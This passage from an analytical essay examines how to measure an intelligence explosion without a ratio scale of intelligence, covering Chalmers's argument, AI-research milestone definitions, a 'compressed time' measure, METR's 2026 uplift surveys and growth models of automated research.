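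G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b)

If the first machine has twice the human level of G, it can create one with at least four times the human level. That machine can create one with at least eight times the human level, and so on past every finite level.

This condition compares ratios, and an ordinal scale doesn't fix ratios. The endless sequence from earlier scores 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on without ever reaching 120. If people are at 100, the first machine is 10% ahead of them, but its successor is only 4.5% ahead of it, so G doesn't amplify itself. If we replace each score x with 20/(120 − x), the order stays the same, but the scores become 1, 2, 4 and 8, and G does amplify itself. After seven generations, machines score 128 times the human level on the new scale but only 119.8 on the old one.

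Chalmers adds that one might also require the numbers to match degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". This requirement would rule out such tricks but bring back the kind of scale he was trying to avoid.

The link he requires between G and H is much weaker. For every level of H, some level of G has to be high enough to guarantee it. Rescaling G doesn't affect this, because it only changes the numbers assigned to the levels. If H is a definite achievement, such as designing a working vaccine in a day, the argument needs only an ordering of the levels of G. It then assumes that improvements in G won't stall before machines reach the level needed for that achievement, and whether this is true doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered.

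Chalmers considers it an open question how closely different capacities are linked. An explosion in programming ability might do little to improve the ability to solve social problems or make peace. He also suggests that better designers might be better at creating happy systems without being happier themselves.

### Dogs, mice and the Manhattan Project

Chalmers uses a comparison with mice to convey how far machines would go. In his 2012 reply to critics, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks this being would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, if not mice.

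The speed-up in this example is well defined. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being works 158 million times as fast as the whole project. But there is no rule for converting that number into a comparison with the intelligence of dogs or mice. A mouse that thought 158 million times as fast would presumably still not build a bomb, while the imagined being only does quickly what people have already done.

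Taken seriously, the comparison with mice therefore also implies that machines could do things that no number of people could do in any amount of time. This claim doesn't require a scale of intelligence, but it is much harder to support than a claim about speed, because people working together for centuries can do a great deal that no individual can.

Chalmers agrees with Hutter that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. He suggests distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which improvements count as intelligence.

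### Milestones and the time between them

The economist Robin Hanson called Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be significant, arguing that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored how long that would take. Timing is also the easiest part of the claim to state without an intelligence scale.

A milestone is the first time AI can do a particular thing. Rescaling intelligence doesn't change when AI reaches a given level, so the number of months between two milestones is the same on every scale. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, which uses doublings of world output, also relies on dates, but it needs a measure of output as well.

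Recent forecasts define their milestones by what AI can do or by what would happen if people or AI systems were missing. Four of the definitions below come from a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The other three come from work by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, including its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
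| Adequacy in AI research | AI systems make some progress with no people involved |
| Parity in AI research | Removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people |
| Full automation of AI research | Firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25% |
| Supremacy in AI research | Removing the people would speed progress up |
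| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Most of these only require ranking outcomes. For example, parity depends on whether a company would be further behind after a year without its people or a year without its AI. The two losses needn't add up to 100%. Farms would produce nothing without people, but they would probably also lose well over 90% of their output without machines.

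As written, two of the definitions need more than an order. "Much better" in the definition of superintelligence refers to the size of a gap, and the 25% threshold depends on the benchmark's scale. Suppose a company's models would gain 10 index points in a year with its staff and 7.5 without them, which is 25% less. On another scale, where the score doubles with every 5 index points, the same two paths could start at 1 and end at 4 and 2.83, which makes the gain without staff 39% smaller. Stating the threshold in time solves this problem. Progress that is 25% slower takes a third longer, so the definition could require that the company without staff reach in 16 months what it would otherwise have reached in a year.

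Measuring automation as a percentage of tasks has a similar weakness. A simple model by METR's Thomas Kwa forecasts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Whether automation has reached 99% depends on how one divides the work into tasks and weights them.

A short gap between two milestones is striking if they are far apart in other respects. Planned Obsolescence guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year after that. If the last guess is right, people would go from doing useful AI research to getting in the way in under a year, which is striking. But the same post warns that changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple a short forecast. Some milestones, such as adequacy, would also be hard to notice, because nobody is likely to hand research over to AI systems that can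 barely do it.

Forecasters may also need a scale to predict a milestone that they defined without one. In the AI Futures Project's model, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence depends heavily on how fast AI improves at "research taste", or judgement in choosing what to investigate. Kokotajlo's median for this parameter was 3.0 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2.1. According to the AI Futures Project, using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the gap from 1 year to 1.75 years. The length of the gap has a clear meaning, but the forecast relies on a rate of improvement on a scale of research taste.

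### Compressed time

We can also show that a gap is short by comparing it with the time people would have needed. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes the worry in these terms, as many years of progress at the current rate compressed into months.

To make this exact, let x(t) be the best AI system's score at time t, and let x₀(t) be the score it would have had if people had done all the research without AI. Define τ(t) by

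x(t) = x₀(τ(t))

τ(t) is the date at which human research alone would have reached the level that AI has reached at time t. If AI in 2030 is as good as human research alone would have made it by 2045, then τ(2030) = 2045. The slope τ′ is the number of years of human-only progress made per calendar year. It equals 1 when AI contributes nothing.

No monotone rescaling changes τ. Let f be any increasing function, and let y = f(x) and y₀ = f(x₀) be the two paths on the new scale. Applying f to both sides of the definition gives

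y(t) = f(x₀(τ(t))) = y₀(τ(t))

The same τ therefore satisfies the definition on the new scale. It is the only solution if the human-only path is always rising, because the path then passes each level only once.

In the following example, human research alone would raise the score by one point a year from a starting score of 1.

| Calendar year | Actual score x | log₂ x | Human-only years needed (τ) | Human-only years gained |
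|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 15 | 8 |

Progress speeds up on the original scale but is steady on the logarithmic one, where human research alone would have slowed down, taking 1, 2, 4 and 8 years for successive points. The last column is the same on both scales. In these terms, an explosion is a sustained rise in τ′ to very high values.

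In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers a simple case where human research alone would produce the path A(t) and automation produces A(10t). Then τ = 10t, and each year brings a decade of human-only progress. Ord points out that this would create many of the dangers of an explosion even though the curve keeps its basic shape. For example, a rival six months behind the leader would be behind by five years of human-only progress, and society would have a tenth of the time to learn from each generation of AI.

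Ord also thinks an explosion could have several phases, which are easy to describe with τ′. If human research alone would keep improving AI exponentially, τ′ starts close to 1 and rises as automation shortens the time needed to develop each generation. When that time can't get any shorter, τ′ settles at a high constant value. It then falls towards zero as the systems approach a ceiling.

τ requires a single order of levels, though not equal intervals between them. If AI is 20 years ahead of the human-only path in mathematics and one year ahead in writing, each ability has its own τ, and combining them requires weights. Human research alone might also never reach some levels. τ would then have no finite value, which would be the strongest form of Chalmers's comparison with mice. This would show that machines had gone beyond what people could achieve alone, but not how far beyond.

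### Estimates of the speed-up in 2026

The main weakness of compressed time is that nobody observes x₀. Every leading company uses AI to develop AI, so one has to estimate what would have happened if they hadn't. The estimate depends on what is held fixed in that imagined history. For example, revenue from AI products pays for chips, and it isn't obvious whether researchers working without AI should still get those chips.

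Researchers can observe both paths in small experiments, as METR did when it compared people using an older and a newer model. Comparisons with no AI at all are harder because many developers now refuse to work without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* also notes that developers now often run several agents at once, so time per task no longer measures how much they get done. METR's Amy Deng has investigated an alternative using 5,305 transcripts of colleagues' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

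In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as their last month's. This is compressed time for one person's job, and it requires only a judgement that two amounts of work are equally valuable. METR also asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI, which requires a ratio scale of value. It expected the answers to match, so that someone who would have needed two months would also say they would have produced half the value, but the answers differed noticeably.

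Median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4× to 2×, depending on the question, while the median gain in speed was 3×. On one question, people put the gain in value at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. METR doubts that people can answer these questions accurately, because the developers in its 2025 trial misjudged their own time savings. METR's staff, who knew this, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven people reported gains of at least 10× on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain.

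The AI Futures Project forecasts the Automated Coder partly from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its mid-2026 update, Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2×, assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and expected the Automated Coder at 20×. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from an uplift of 1.2× would take 33 months, and starting from 4×, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, would take 13 months.

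Kokotajlo's assumptions imply an uplift of about 6× after a year, much more than the 2.5× that METR's respondents expected, although the respondents were forecasting the value of all their work. The assumed doubling time is based partly on surveys at Anthropic, in which uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. These two figures are not quite comparable, because the 1.25× is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the 4× is a geometric mean from a later survey.

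The AI Futures Project used to treat the current pace of progress as the pace people would have achieved alone. It now considers this assumption increasingly false, because AI has begun to speed up research. If AI already makes progress 1.3 times as fast, and progress later becomes ten times as fast as today, it will be 13 times as fast as people would have achieved alone. As AI does more of the research, recent trends become a worse guide to how fast people would progress without it.

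### Counting AI workers

Counting AI researchers of a fixed quality, or measuring how fast they work, avoids the need for a human-only path. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the kind of growth that Ord calls a labour explosion, in which research labour L is compute C times the efficiency A of the AI researchers. In Ord's simplified version, efficiency grows according to

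A′ = cL^λ A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. It is below 1 when they duplicate each other's work. A higher β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as efficiency rises. Substituting CA for L gives

A′ = cC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation X′ = gX^φ with φ = 1 + λ − β. If compute stays constant, growth is hyperbolic when λ > β, meaning that the researchers added by each doubling of efficiency more than offset the increased difficulty of finding ideas.

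If λ − β is 0.2, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. With λ − β at −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer. These conclusions don't depend on a scale of intelligence, because A is in effect a count of researchers.

The full model has several research sectors that can speed each other up, and higher economic output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5% of research in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

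Such models usually assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this assumption implausible because research divides into only so many useful tasks, but it still describes a technological explosion as probable. If researchers beyond the first million add nothing in the simplified model, then past that point λ is effectively zero and φ falls to 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential whenever ideas get harder to find.

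Running the same researchers faster avoids the problem of dividing the work, but some steps still take time. In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project changed its model so that software improvements take effect only after a new training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

Planned Obsolescence predicts that the number of researchers will rise from thousands to millions at parity, which would be extraordinary even if none of them were smarter than the people they replaced. But a count works only as long as the researchers are equally good. If one new model can replace ten old ones on one project and a thousand on another, and can solve a problem that no number of old ones could, it isn't equivalent to any single number of old models.
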